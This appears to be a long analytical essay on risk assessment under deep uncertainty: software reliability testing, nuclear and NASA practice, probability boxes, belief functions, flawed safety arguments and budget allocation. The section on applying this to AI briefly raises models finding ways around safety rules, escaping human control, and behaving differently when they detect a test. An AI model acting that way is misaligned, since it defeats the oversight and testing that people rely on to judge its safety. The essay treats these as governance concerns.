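Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they don't. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had earlier tested independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. They found far more shared failures than independence would produce, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

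That leaves confidence in how engineers built the software. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and then sees it succeed on all of *n* projects, should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, there is still an 8 per cent chance that the next product misses its target. For a target of one in a billion, even that figure is optimistic, because nobody could confirm that the first ten products had met it.

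### Replies to the testing argument

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe one group that wants to give up on probabilities for design errors and another that thinks the results vindicate the existing aviation rules, since nobody can do better. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both. Choosing between two sets of development practices requires judging which will lead to fewer accidents, and that is a question about probability. They also think the public should know if engineers have little reason to be confident in a system before it enters service.

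The testing argument is also much weaker for modest targets. Engineers can readily test to the target in the first row of the table, and cheap computers now allow far more simulated testing than in 1993, though engineers then have to trust the simulator. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, an operator that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

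*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software failures can be random because the inputs that trigger them can arrive by chance. This answers some engineers' objection that a program that fails on one input will always fail on that input. The generator controller always fails in freezing weather, but whether it is freezing on the night of a power cut is a matter of chance, so the failure has a frequency.

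This reply also shows how statistical evidence can mislead. Ten thousand successful starts in summer are no evidence about winter. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, and that someone must have noticed every past failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A failure rate based on trouble-free hours with GPS available would have been misleading, however many hours were recorded.

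### Digital controls in a nuclear plant

Unlike a flight control computer, which works continuously, a reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers state its reliability per demand. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is feasible in a laboratory. Littlewood and Strigini cite much stricter requirements of 1 in 10 million for Britain's Sizewell B and 1 in a billion for a later British design. Designers can aim for such figures by pairing a computer with a simpler system of a different kind and multiplying the two failure probabilities, but the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

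Nuclear analysts have tried to include software failures in PRAs. A National Research Council committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to do so in 1997, and Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed methods for the agency, including tests based on a PRA's own accident scenarios. In the generator example, the original sequence has a frequency of 5 in a million per year. A shared software error with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping both generators adds 0.5 in a million, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance adds 5 in a million, doubling the original frequency. Many PRAs use a figure chosen by judgement, so how much software contributes to the estimated risk depends largely on that choice.

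NRC policy mostly avoids the need for a figure. Since 1993 the agency has had applicants assume that an error could disable every copy of a digital safety system at once, and show that the plant could cope, usually with a different kind of backup. In 2023 the Commission kept this option and added one that uses PRA. Under the staff's guidance, analysts can set the probability of the shared failure to 1 and recalculate the core damage frequency. If that frequency rises by less than 1 in a million per year, and the frequency of large releases stays below a similar limit, the plant needs less protection against the failure.

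The generator controllers would fail this test. Power losses happen 0.05 times a year and the crew fails to restore power one time in ten, so the sequence would have a frequency of 0.005 per year, or 5,000 times the limit. The plant would need something like a manual start that bypasses the program. If software were needed only once a century and had an independent backup that fails once in 100,000 demands, it would pass, with a frequency of 0.1 in a million per year.

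This use of a common assessment is clever because the analysts don't need to estimate the software's reliability. But the PRA must already contain the relevant accidents, and it may have no sequence for a software error that starts equipment at the wrong moment.

### NASA's margin for unknown hazards

NASA's system safety handbook, published in two volumes in 2011 and 2014, takes a middle course by adding a margin to the calculated risk to cover hazards that a PRA leaves out or underrates. Both Space Shuttle accidents involved underrated hazards that managers had come to accept. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the booster seals before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, and had seen foam hit the heat shield before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

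NASA's limit for commercial flights to the space station is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. If analysts expected unknown and underestimated hazards to add as much risk as the known ones, the calculated risk would have to be 1 in 540 or lower for the true risk to meet that limit.

Analysts size the margin by comparing early risk estimates with what flight experience later revealed. Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts took the latest PRA and put back the faults that engineers had since fixed. They estimated that each early flight had about a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, and each of the last flights about 1 in 90. In the 1980s, some managers had believed the chance was 1 in 100,000. The margin should therefore be largest for a new vehicle, particularly one with untried technology and a tight schedule, and it can shrink as flights reveal problems.

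There is little evidence for any particular margin. The Shuttle had 2 fatal accidents in 135 flights, which is compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 21. If a PRA had put the risk at 1 in 130, the true figure could be anywhere from a third of that to six times as high. Other rockets add data, but someone has to decide which ones resemble the new one. If the margin is a multiple of the calculated risk, a team that overlooks hazards calculates a low risk and then adds a small margin.

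Still, some margin is better than none, since leaving it out amounts to claiming that the analysts have missed nothing. The margin is a practical version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, with a number taken from the record of similar projects. Engineers can't tell from it what to fix, so NASA also needs design rules and inspections.

### Do all five industries combine the two approaches?

Touzet and colleagues report that all five industries combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, which is true of nuclear power, aviation and finance. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. In finance, banks estimate the probability of large losses, and supervisors test whether the banks could survive a prescribed recession.

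Submarines fit less well. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. It accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, so it rules out probabilistic risk assessments. Touzet and colleagues cite a partly probabilistic study of fires in new lithium-ion batteries, but its purpose was to improve the design rather than to support certification.

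For cybersecurity, their main deterministic example is a scoring system that rates how severe a software vulnerability is and largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it. Such a score is still not a requirement, because a system with a bad score has not failed a prescribed test. The remaining three industries regularly use both approaches to decide whether something is acceptable, which shows that the combination is workable but not that safety depends on it.

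Software assurance also fits poorly into a division between deterministic and probabilistic approaches. A level A certificate records that people followed demanding practices, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe or estimate how often it will fail. Regulators have found no better method for software, the part of an airliner most like an AI system.

### Applying the combination to AI

Touzet and colleagues want AI governance to use both approaches. They propose that developers build quantitative risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, they also want deterministic safety proofs, because they think the probability of such harms must be zero.

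None of the five industries eliminates the risk of catastrophe. Aviation regulators tolerate a small probability of one, and a reactor that passes a prescribed test can still face conditions worse than those the test covers, as Fukushima Daiichi did.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot yet supply such proofs. A deterministic analysis needs a stable list of accidents to guard against, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything and which may have undiscovered abilities. A model may also find ways around a rule that seemed sound, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe and into methods of interpreting existing models.

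A proof would help only as far as its assumptions hold. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A bridge builder can allow for a mismatch by using thicker steel, but software usually has no equivalent. To prove that an AI won't help a terrorist or escape human control, someone would first have to define those acts mathematically. Proofs about narrower matters, such as which computers a model can reach, are more realistic and could still rule out some routes to disaster.

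AI failures are mostly systematic in the sense of IEC 61508, because they come from how developers trained and deployed a model and seldom from hardware faults. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, therefore left hardware reliability techniques out of their review of methods that AI companies could borrow. They also thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve political and economic events as well as technical ones.

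AI has one advantage over flight software, which is that it gets far more use. If a popular model handled 3 billion conversations without causing a certain harm, the 3/n rule would put the risk below one in a billion per conversation, but only under the conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood set. Those conditions would rarely hold, because developers keep changing their models, some users search for inputs that nobody has tried, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. People may also not notice a harm, such as help with a weapon, until long after the conversation. Heavy use is therefore much better evidence about frequent, visible failures, such as wrong answers to routine questions, than about catastrophes.

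## How can a poorly known probability be represented?

Software standards require no failure rate at all, while seismologists draw a full probability curve. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) sorted these approaches and the options between them into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Specialists generally have to claim more knowledge at each higher level. The table applies the levels to the example plant, where the two well-studied hazards add up to 50 in a million per year and the limit is 100. All frequencies in the table use the same unit.

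| Level | What specialists say about the third hazard | Result for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Hazard identification | How it could happen | An entry on a list |
| 1. Worst case | The greatest harm it could do | A maximum loss, with no frequency |
| 2. Plausible upper bound | At most 100 | A total of at most 150 |
| 3. Best estimate | About 1 | A total of 51 |
| 4. One distribution | A median of 1 and an error factor of 100 | A mean total of 100.3 |
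| 5. Family of distributions | The same curve, kept apart from chance variation | The same mean, plus an accident probability for each possible frequency |

Based on the same specialists' knowledge, the assessment is inconclusive at level 2, but the plant passes at level 3 and narrowly fails at level 4.

Levels 0 and 1 use scenarios without probabilities. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains that a list of hazards is enough when the policy is to accept no risk, or when precautions are cheap and the decision is clear. If a $500 valve would prevent the third hazard, the plant can buy it without knowing how often that hazard would occur. A worst case is harder to use because someone can always imagine a worse one.

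At level 2, engineers assume the worst conditions they can reasonably expect. Fire safety engineers usually do this when they choose the fires that a public building must withstand. Like the pessimistic earthquake figure that halved a component's apparent importance, these upper bounds are a poor guide to ranking, because the hazard with the highest bound may not have the highest mean.

### An interval for the third hazard

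Suppose the specialists will say only that the third hazard's frequency lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 per year. To get an interval for the total, the analyst adds up the lowest values and then the highest:

lowest total = 50 + 0.01 = 50.01 in a million per year

highest total = 50 + 100 = 150 in a million per year

The total is therefore between about 5 and 15 in 100,000 per year. This range includes the limit of 10 in 100,000, so it does not establish whether the total exceeds the limit, whereas a single mean would always give a definite answer.

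An undecided result can still be useful because it shows what the regulator needs to find out. The plant passes if the third hazard's frequency is below 50 in a million per year, or 1 in 20,000. Specialists who can't estimate the frequency may still be able to say whether they can rule out values above that limit.

To turn the interval into a mean, the analyst has to add an assumption that the specialists didn't supply. Two possible assumptions seem neutral, and nothing the specialists know favours either. The first treats every frequency in the interval as equally likely. The mean is then 50 in a million, and the plant slightly exceeds its limit. The second treats every factor of ten as equally likely, so that the frequency is as likely to be between 1 and 10 in a million as between 10 and 100. The mean is then 11 in a million, and the plant passes easily with 61.

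Intervals have problems too. Abrahamsson finds it paradoxical that people who cannot know a value should know its exact bounds. The plant would pass if the specialists lowered their upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000, but it's hard to believe that anyone knows such a hazard well enough to tell these bounds apart. Intervals also widen quickly when analysts multiply them. If a sequence has three steps and each probability is known only to within a factor of 10, the product is known only to within a factor of 1,000.

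### Probability boxes

The specialists may know more than a range but not enough to draw a curve. Say they give the third hazard a median of 1 in a million and a 90 per cent chance of being below 10 in a million, keep the same outer bounds, and refuse to say anything more about the shape. Many curves fit these statements. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, describe how to enclose all of them between two cumulative curves, which together form a probability box, or p-box. For any frequency *x*,

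F_low(x) ≤ P(true frequency ≤ x) ≤ F_high(x)

To find the highest possible mean, the analyst pushes each portion of the probability as far up as the statements allow. Half of it can sit at 1, another 40 per cent at 10 and the last 10 per cent at 100. For the lowest mean, the same portions go to 0.01, 1 and 10:

highest mean = 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5

lowest mean = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.4

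The plant's mean total is therefore between 51 and 65 in a million, so the plant passes whatever the shape of the curve. This result depends on the two extra judgements, because the interval alone left open whether the plant would pass. There may still be up to a 10 per cent chance that the true total is over the limit.

Ferson and colleagues list five ways to obtain a p-box. Analysts can assume a type of curve and give ranges for its parameters, calculate the quantity from others that are easier to estimate, or update a set of prior opinions with data. They can also work from known constraints, as in the example, or from measurements. Assuming a type of curve is the easiest method, which also makes it the hardest to defend.

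The method is attractive for hazards that interact, because analysts can calculate bounds that hold however the inputs depend on one another. But Abrahamsson notes that analysts who know something about the dependence can't use that knowledge to tighten the bounds unless they assume full independence.

### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in which an analyst can assign probability to a range without dividing it among the values inside. Shafer compares evidence to a witness who may or may not be reliable. Suppose a study concludes that the third hazard's frequency is below 10 in a million, and the analyst gives the study an 80 per cent chance of being reliable. If the study is unreliable, it is no evidence either way, so the analyst assigns a weight of 0.8 to the range from 0.01 to 10 in a million and the remaining 0.2 to the full range from 0.01 to 100.

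Each claim then gets two numbers. Its belief is the total weight of the ranges that lie entirely within the claim, and its plausibility is the total weight of the ranges that overlap with it. If m(a) is the weight on range *a*, then for a claim B

Bel(B) = sum of m(a) over every a inside B

Pls(B) = sum of m(a) over every a that overlaps B

The plant meets its limit if the third hazard's frequency is at most 50 in a million. The claim that the plant meets its limit has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, so the claim that it exceeds the limit has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2. With ordinary probabilities, the analyst would have to split the remaining 0.2 between meeting and exceeding the limit without any evidence for the split.

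Dempster's rule, the usual rule for combining evidence from several sources, is controversial because of how it handles conflicting evidence. Suppose one specialist gives a weight of 0.99 to "low" and 0.01 to "medium", while another gives 0.99 to "high" and 0.01 to "medium". The rule discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales what is left. Only "medium" is left, so it gets a weight of 1, even though both specialists thought it very unlikely.

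In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) identify a more basic difficulty, that phrases such as "degree of belief" lack a clear enough meaning in this theory. They also cite the mathematician Roger Cooke, who reported that artificial intelligence researchers took up many such alternatives in the 1970s and 1980s and then largely returned to Bayesian probability.

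### One curve or a family of curves

At level 4, the analyst merges chance and ignorance into one distribution of outcomes, while level 5 keeps them separate. If the third hazard has a median of 1 in a million and an error factor of 100, its 90 per cent range runs from 0.01 to 100 in a million. The chance of at least one severe accident at the plant in 40 years is then about 0.2 per cent at the bottom of the range and 0.6 per cent at the top.

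Analysts usually calculate this by nesting one round of random sampling inside another, simulating many possible histories for each draw of the uncertain quantities. With 10,000 draws in each round, this takes 100 million runs. Abrahamsson considers it perhaps the most powerful method when done correctly, though it doesn't address doubt about the shapes of the input probability distributions.

Regulators can still get a single figure from a level 5 analysis. Helton and Sallaberry (2007), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Expected Dose*, show how this could work for the Yucca Mountain repository. In one hypothetical case, they sampled 100 sets of uncertain inputs and averaged the dose over random disruptions for each set. This gave 100 curves of expected dose over time, which they then averaged. The regulations required an expected dose but didn't define it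 precisely, so analysts had calculated it in different ways. People had also sometimes misread intermediate curves that looked alike but represented different things.

### Can one distribution express any state of knowledge?

Many Bayesians think that intervals and belief functions are unnecessary. Flage and colleagues quote George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who advised the NRC on reactor safety: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." On this view, giving an event a probability of 0.3 means being as unsure about it as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 per cent of the balls are red. These Bayesians argue that anyone can make such a comparison, however little they know, and that people who struggle to choose a number need better elicitation methods rather than new mathematics.

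In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) also answers people who see no point in calculating a very uncertain risk. He argues that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates the risk, and he expects people to make better decisions when they have peer-reviewed figures. But he credits analysts for not rushing to assign failure rates to software on dubious assumptions, and he insists that numbers are never the sole basis for a safety decision.

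Flage and colleagues object that the same probability can rest on very different knowledge. Most people would give an ordinary coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, but someone who knows nothing about a process with two possible outcomes might also give each outcome 0.5. The Bayesian Dennis Lindley suggested writing the coin's probability as 100/200 and the other as 1/2, to show how firmly the analyst holds each. If the first trial of each process produces the outcome in question, the coin's probability rises only to 101/201, while the other rises to 2/3. Flage and colleagues reply that this takes two numbers, just as an interval does.

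Lindley's device is a good but incomplete answer. A curve for an unknown frequency also shows how much an estimate would change with new data, since a wide curve moves more than a narrow one. But two teams could draw identical curves for the third hazard, one after three years of study and the other after an afternoon, and a regulator who saw only the curves would have no reason to trust one team more.

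This matters most when the analyst and the decision-maker are different people. Someone deciding alone can reasonably act on their own degrees of belief, but a minister who gets a probability from a consultant is acting on the consultant's. In *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, Aven and Zio (2010) doubt that everyone affected will be satisfied with the subjective judgements of a group of analysts.

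Even so, Flage and colleagues would use intervals only when the evidence naturally comes in that form, and otherwise keep exact probabilities and describe the knowledge behind them. An analyst who finds one number arbitrary has to choose two for an interval, and the group has found that people need a lot of practice to think this way. Their approach is close in practice to what Apostolakis wants. Both sides would give the third hazard a number, and they disagree mainly about whether that number fully describes the uncertainty.

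### Rating the knowledge behind a number

Flage and colleagues describe a simple rating for the strength of that knowledge. It is weak if at least one of these is true:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- People understand the phenomena poorly, and models are missing or predict badly.

Knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the models are accurate. Anything between weak and strong is medium. At the example plant, knowledge about equipment failures might rate as strong and knowledge about fires as medium. Knowledge about the third hazard is clearly weak.

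Analysts also check how much each assumption matters. For instance, an analyst studying a chemical plant might assume that leaking gas ignites immediately. The analyst then recalculates the expected deaths with a 30-second delay, judges how likely such a delay is, and scores the assumption accordingly. An assumption is critical if it has weak support and a departure from it would raise the risk a lot. Critical assumptions are the first to investigate further.

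The rating is easy to produce and understand, but it is coarse, since a hazard with one weakness gets the same label as a hazard with all four. The label also doesn't show whether the number is more likely to be too high or too low. If the plant's total is 100.3 and the third hazard is marked "weak", the regulator has a reason to be careful but still has to decide whether the plant passes.

Zeng and Zio (2020), in *A new framework for multi-hazards risk aggregation*, go further by taking such ratings into account when they combine hazards into a total risk. They rate how far each hazard's assessment can be trusted, based on the strength of knowledge and the fidelity of the model, and illustrate the method with two groups of hazards at nuclear plants. This keeps the convenience of a common assessment, but the total also depends on the weights chosen for the trust criteria, so the regulator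 would want to see the separate ratings as well.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Apostolakis observes that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this suspicion into a calculation. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, then

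P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Say the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, optimistic for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb knew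 the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Uncertainty about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own method. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million.

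### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The main reassurance is that the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of similar or more violent collisions caused by cosmic rays.

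An influential analysis for RHIC used this reasoning to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk estimate. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare.

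*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a 2008 safety analysis, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Using this figure in the example instead of one in a billion hardly changes the result, which is still one in a million.

Ord and colleagues instead worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final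 assessment of the LHC's safety.

That last input is the weak point, as Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. The result depends on it almost entirely. With a report that gives one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
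| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A physicist could defend a very low value. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the machine dangerous, just as a mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false. In the RHIC case, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the flawed analysis had. Ord and colleagues use a similar judgement to explain why their method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. Defenders of the LHC can say its supposed dangers are nearly as implausible, though physicists had described mechanisms for them.

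A better way to lower the overall figure is to add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings do this for black holes. They argue that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays should lodge in dense stars, and those stars have lasted too long for the black holes to be dangerous. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But the flaws may not be independent, as with separately written versions of a program, because physicists may have the same blind spot in both arguments.

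The method has much less effect on the example plant. Suppose the third hazard has a modelled probability of 1 in 100 million per year, but the true figure is 1 in 10,000 if the model is wrong. A 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong raises the mean a hundredfold, to about 1 in a million, but raises the plant's total only from 50 to 51. That chance would have to reach about 50 per cent before the plant failed the assessment.

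## Does a decision-maker need one common scale?

A regulator has to decide whether the example plant passes, and can ask for more work if the answer is unclear. The plant's operator, by contrast, has to divide a limited safety budget among hazards, and a dollar spent on fire protection is not available for the third hazard. The main argument for a common assessment is that nobody can do this sensibly without comparing what the money would achieve against each hazard.

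### One budget and two hazards

Suppose the operator has $10 million, and each $5 million spent on fires or the third hazard halves the frequency of severe accidents from that hazard. Before any spending, the frequency for fires is 30 in a million per year. The mean for the third hazard depends on how uncertain the specialists are, so the table uses the means calculated earlier for error factors of 10, 100 and 300. It shows the combined frequency of severe accidents from the two hazards after the spending, per million per year.

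| Mean of the third hazard | All on fires | Even split | All on the third hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 30.7 |
| 50 | 57.5 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 410 | 417.5 | 220 | 132.5 |

To get the lowest total, the operator should spend everything on fires if the mean is below 15, split the money if it is between 15 and 60, and spend everything on the third hazard if it is above 60.

If the operator instead gives each hazard its own $5 million, the total is about 6 above the minimum in the top row, at the minimum in the middle row and 87.5 above it in the bottom row. If the operator excludes the third hazard and spends all the money on fires, the total is at the minimum in the top row but 17.5 and 285 above it in the middle and bottom rows. Treating the third hazard as an absolute priority is the opposite mistake, and in the top row it leaves the plant with three times the risk it could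 have had.

The loss from separate budgets therefore depends on the mean, which nobody knows. A defender of separate budgets can add that the even split is a safe choice, since it is never more than 7.5 worse than the best option for any mean up to 90. Advocates of a common scale can reasonably reply that the even split is best only if the mean is between 15 and 60, so an operator who chooses it is acting as if the mean were in that range, and might as well state that assumption so others can check it.

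### What separate programmes pay for safety

In practice, programmes spend very different amounts to save a year of life. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected cost estimates for 587 US measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Agencies also differed in how much they would pay to save a life. According to *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1988), staff at the EPA alone used figures from $400,000 to $7 million. The NRC valued each person-rem of radiation dose avoided at $1,000, which by one calculation came to $7.4 million per death avoided.

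John Graham called the existing allocation of money "statistical murder". He and Tengs calculated that moving money among 185 of the measures, as a single budget would allow, would save 60,200 more lives a year at the same cost, or the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) found that much of this money did not exist. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the EPA had never put 79 of those into effect. Tengs said the calculation had treated only 20 of the 185 as not implemented at all, so it must have counted the cost of at least 59 rules that were never in force as money available for other uses. The most expensive measure in the original study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, had never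 been proposed.

Heinzerling also objected that the calculation ignored every benefit except quantified lives saved. This matters for poorly known hazards, because a common scale limited to what analysts can count leaves out everything else, as a separate track might. Her criticisms undermine the figure of 60,200 lives but not the logic of the plant example, where one operator controls both budgets. Across a whole country, however, private companies bear much of the cost of a pollution rule, and no official could have spent that money on vaccines.

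### Reasons to keep a guess out of the sum

The plant example assumes that every severe accident is equally bad. Suppose instead that an accident caused by the third hazard would do 1,000 times as much harm as one caused by fire. An operator who minimises expected harm would then spend the whole budget on the third hazard if its mean frequency were above 0.06 in a million per year, or about 1 in 17 million. All the money for fire would go to a hazard whose frequency could be 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million per year, as far as specialists can tell.

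*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026), an article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that in the debate over AI, almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once human extinction is on the other side of the calculation, even though the severity of an outcome is not evidence that it is likely. The article recommends that analysts examine likelihood and consequence separately. Its example is the physicists who worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and who calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself.

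It can still be right for one hazard to dominate. If the harm really is 1,000 times as great and the frequency is well above 1 in 17 million, the third hazard should get the money. But it is a mistake to let it dominate when nobody has tested either figure, and the physicists of 1942 avoided that mistake by analyzing the hazard further.

Analysts can also adjust a guess to get the answer they want. In the plant example, raising the mean from 14 to 16 moves $5 million, and no specialist could say which figure is right. Cutting off the top of a curve would be an easy way to lower an estimate, as in the earlier case where the mean dropped from 50 to 19. But people can adjust a separate criterion too, as the dispute over the NRC's design basis threat showed, and critics can at least challenge the assumption behind a published estimate.

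A third worry is that managers will trust a total such as 10.2 because it looks like a measurement. Reporting a range helps. Leaving the hazard out of the total may make the problem worse, because the remaining total then looks even more certain.

Finally, hazards may need different kinds of response. More sprinklers are a sensible response to fire, while a hazard that nobody understands may need research, and a hazard from a dispensable activity may need a ban. An operator can still compare sprinklers, research and bans as options. That comparison is unnecessary only when the response takes no resources away from managing the other hazards, which might be true of a cheap ban.

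### Ellsberg's urn

The claim that every choice implies a probability comes from a theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described a case in which it fails. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can choose between two bets:

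- $100 if the ball is red
- $100 if it is black

Most people choose red. Then they get another choice:

- $100 if the ball is red or yellow
- $100 if it is black or yellow

Now most people bet on "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both answers, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. The answers also violate Savage's "sure-thing principle", because a yellow draw pays the same under both bets in each pair and so should make no difference to the choice.

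People seem to prefer odds they know, a preference now called ambiguity aversion. Many of the people Ellsberg asked, including Savage, kept to their answers after thinking about the contradiction. Some would still bet on red after one red ball had been taken out.

Ellsberg proposed a rule that describes these choices. For each option, calculate the expected result under the best estimate of the probabilities and again under the worst estimate that still seems reasonable. Then combine them:

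index = ρ × best estimate + (1 − ρ) × worst reasonable expectation

Here ρ is the operator's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose the best estimate of the third hazard's mean is 2.7, but the specialists can't rule out a mean of 100. With ρ at 1/4, the rule is equivalent to using a mean of 76, and all the money goes to the third hazard. With ρ at 3/4, the mean is 27, and the operator splits the money. Fires get all the money only when ρ is above 0.87. The operator would therefore move money back to fires as evidence for the low estimate accumulated.

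In this case an outsider could describe the operator as using a pessimistic probability, because a high frequency is the worst case however the operator spends the money. The urn bets can't be described this way, because the worst mixture of balls depends on the bet. So the argument that a choice reveals a hidden estimate holds for the plant but not for every decision.

Ellsberg anticipated the objection that the rule counts bad possibilities twice, once in the best estimate and again in the worst. He replied that someone who knows the best estimate has little support can sensibly prefer options that do tolerably well under other estimates. He also admitted that the rule favours the status quo, because the risks of familiar arrangements seem better known, though people may be fooling themselves about that.

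The more serious problem is inconsistency over time. Suppose you hold the bet on red or yellow and pay $1 to swap it for the bet on black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and tells you only whether it is yellow. If it isn't, your bet now pays only on black, and you again prefer red, whose odds you know more about, so you pay another $1 to swap back. You end up with what your original bet would have paid, minus $1 if the ball is yellow or $2 if it isn't. You can avoid this by sticking to your plan, but then you have to turn down a bet you prefer at the time.

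### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin drops the best estimate and chooses the option with the best worst case across all the probability distributions that seem possible.

The next table uses the specialists' full interval for the third hazard, from 0.01 to 100 in a million per year. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available at the same frequency.

| Spending | Total if the frequency is 0.01 | Regret | Total if the frequency is 100 | Regret |
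|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on fires | 7.5 | 0 | 107.5 | 52.5 |
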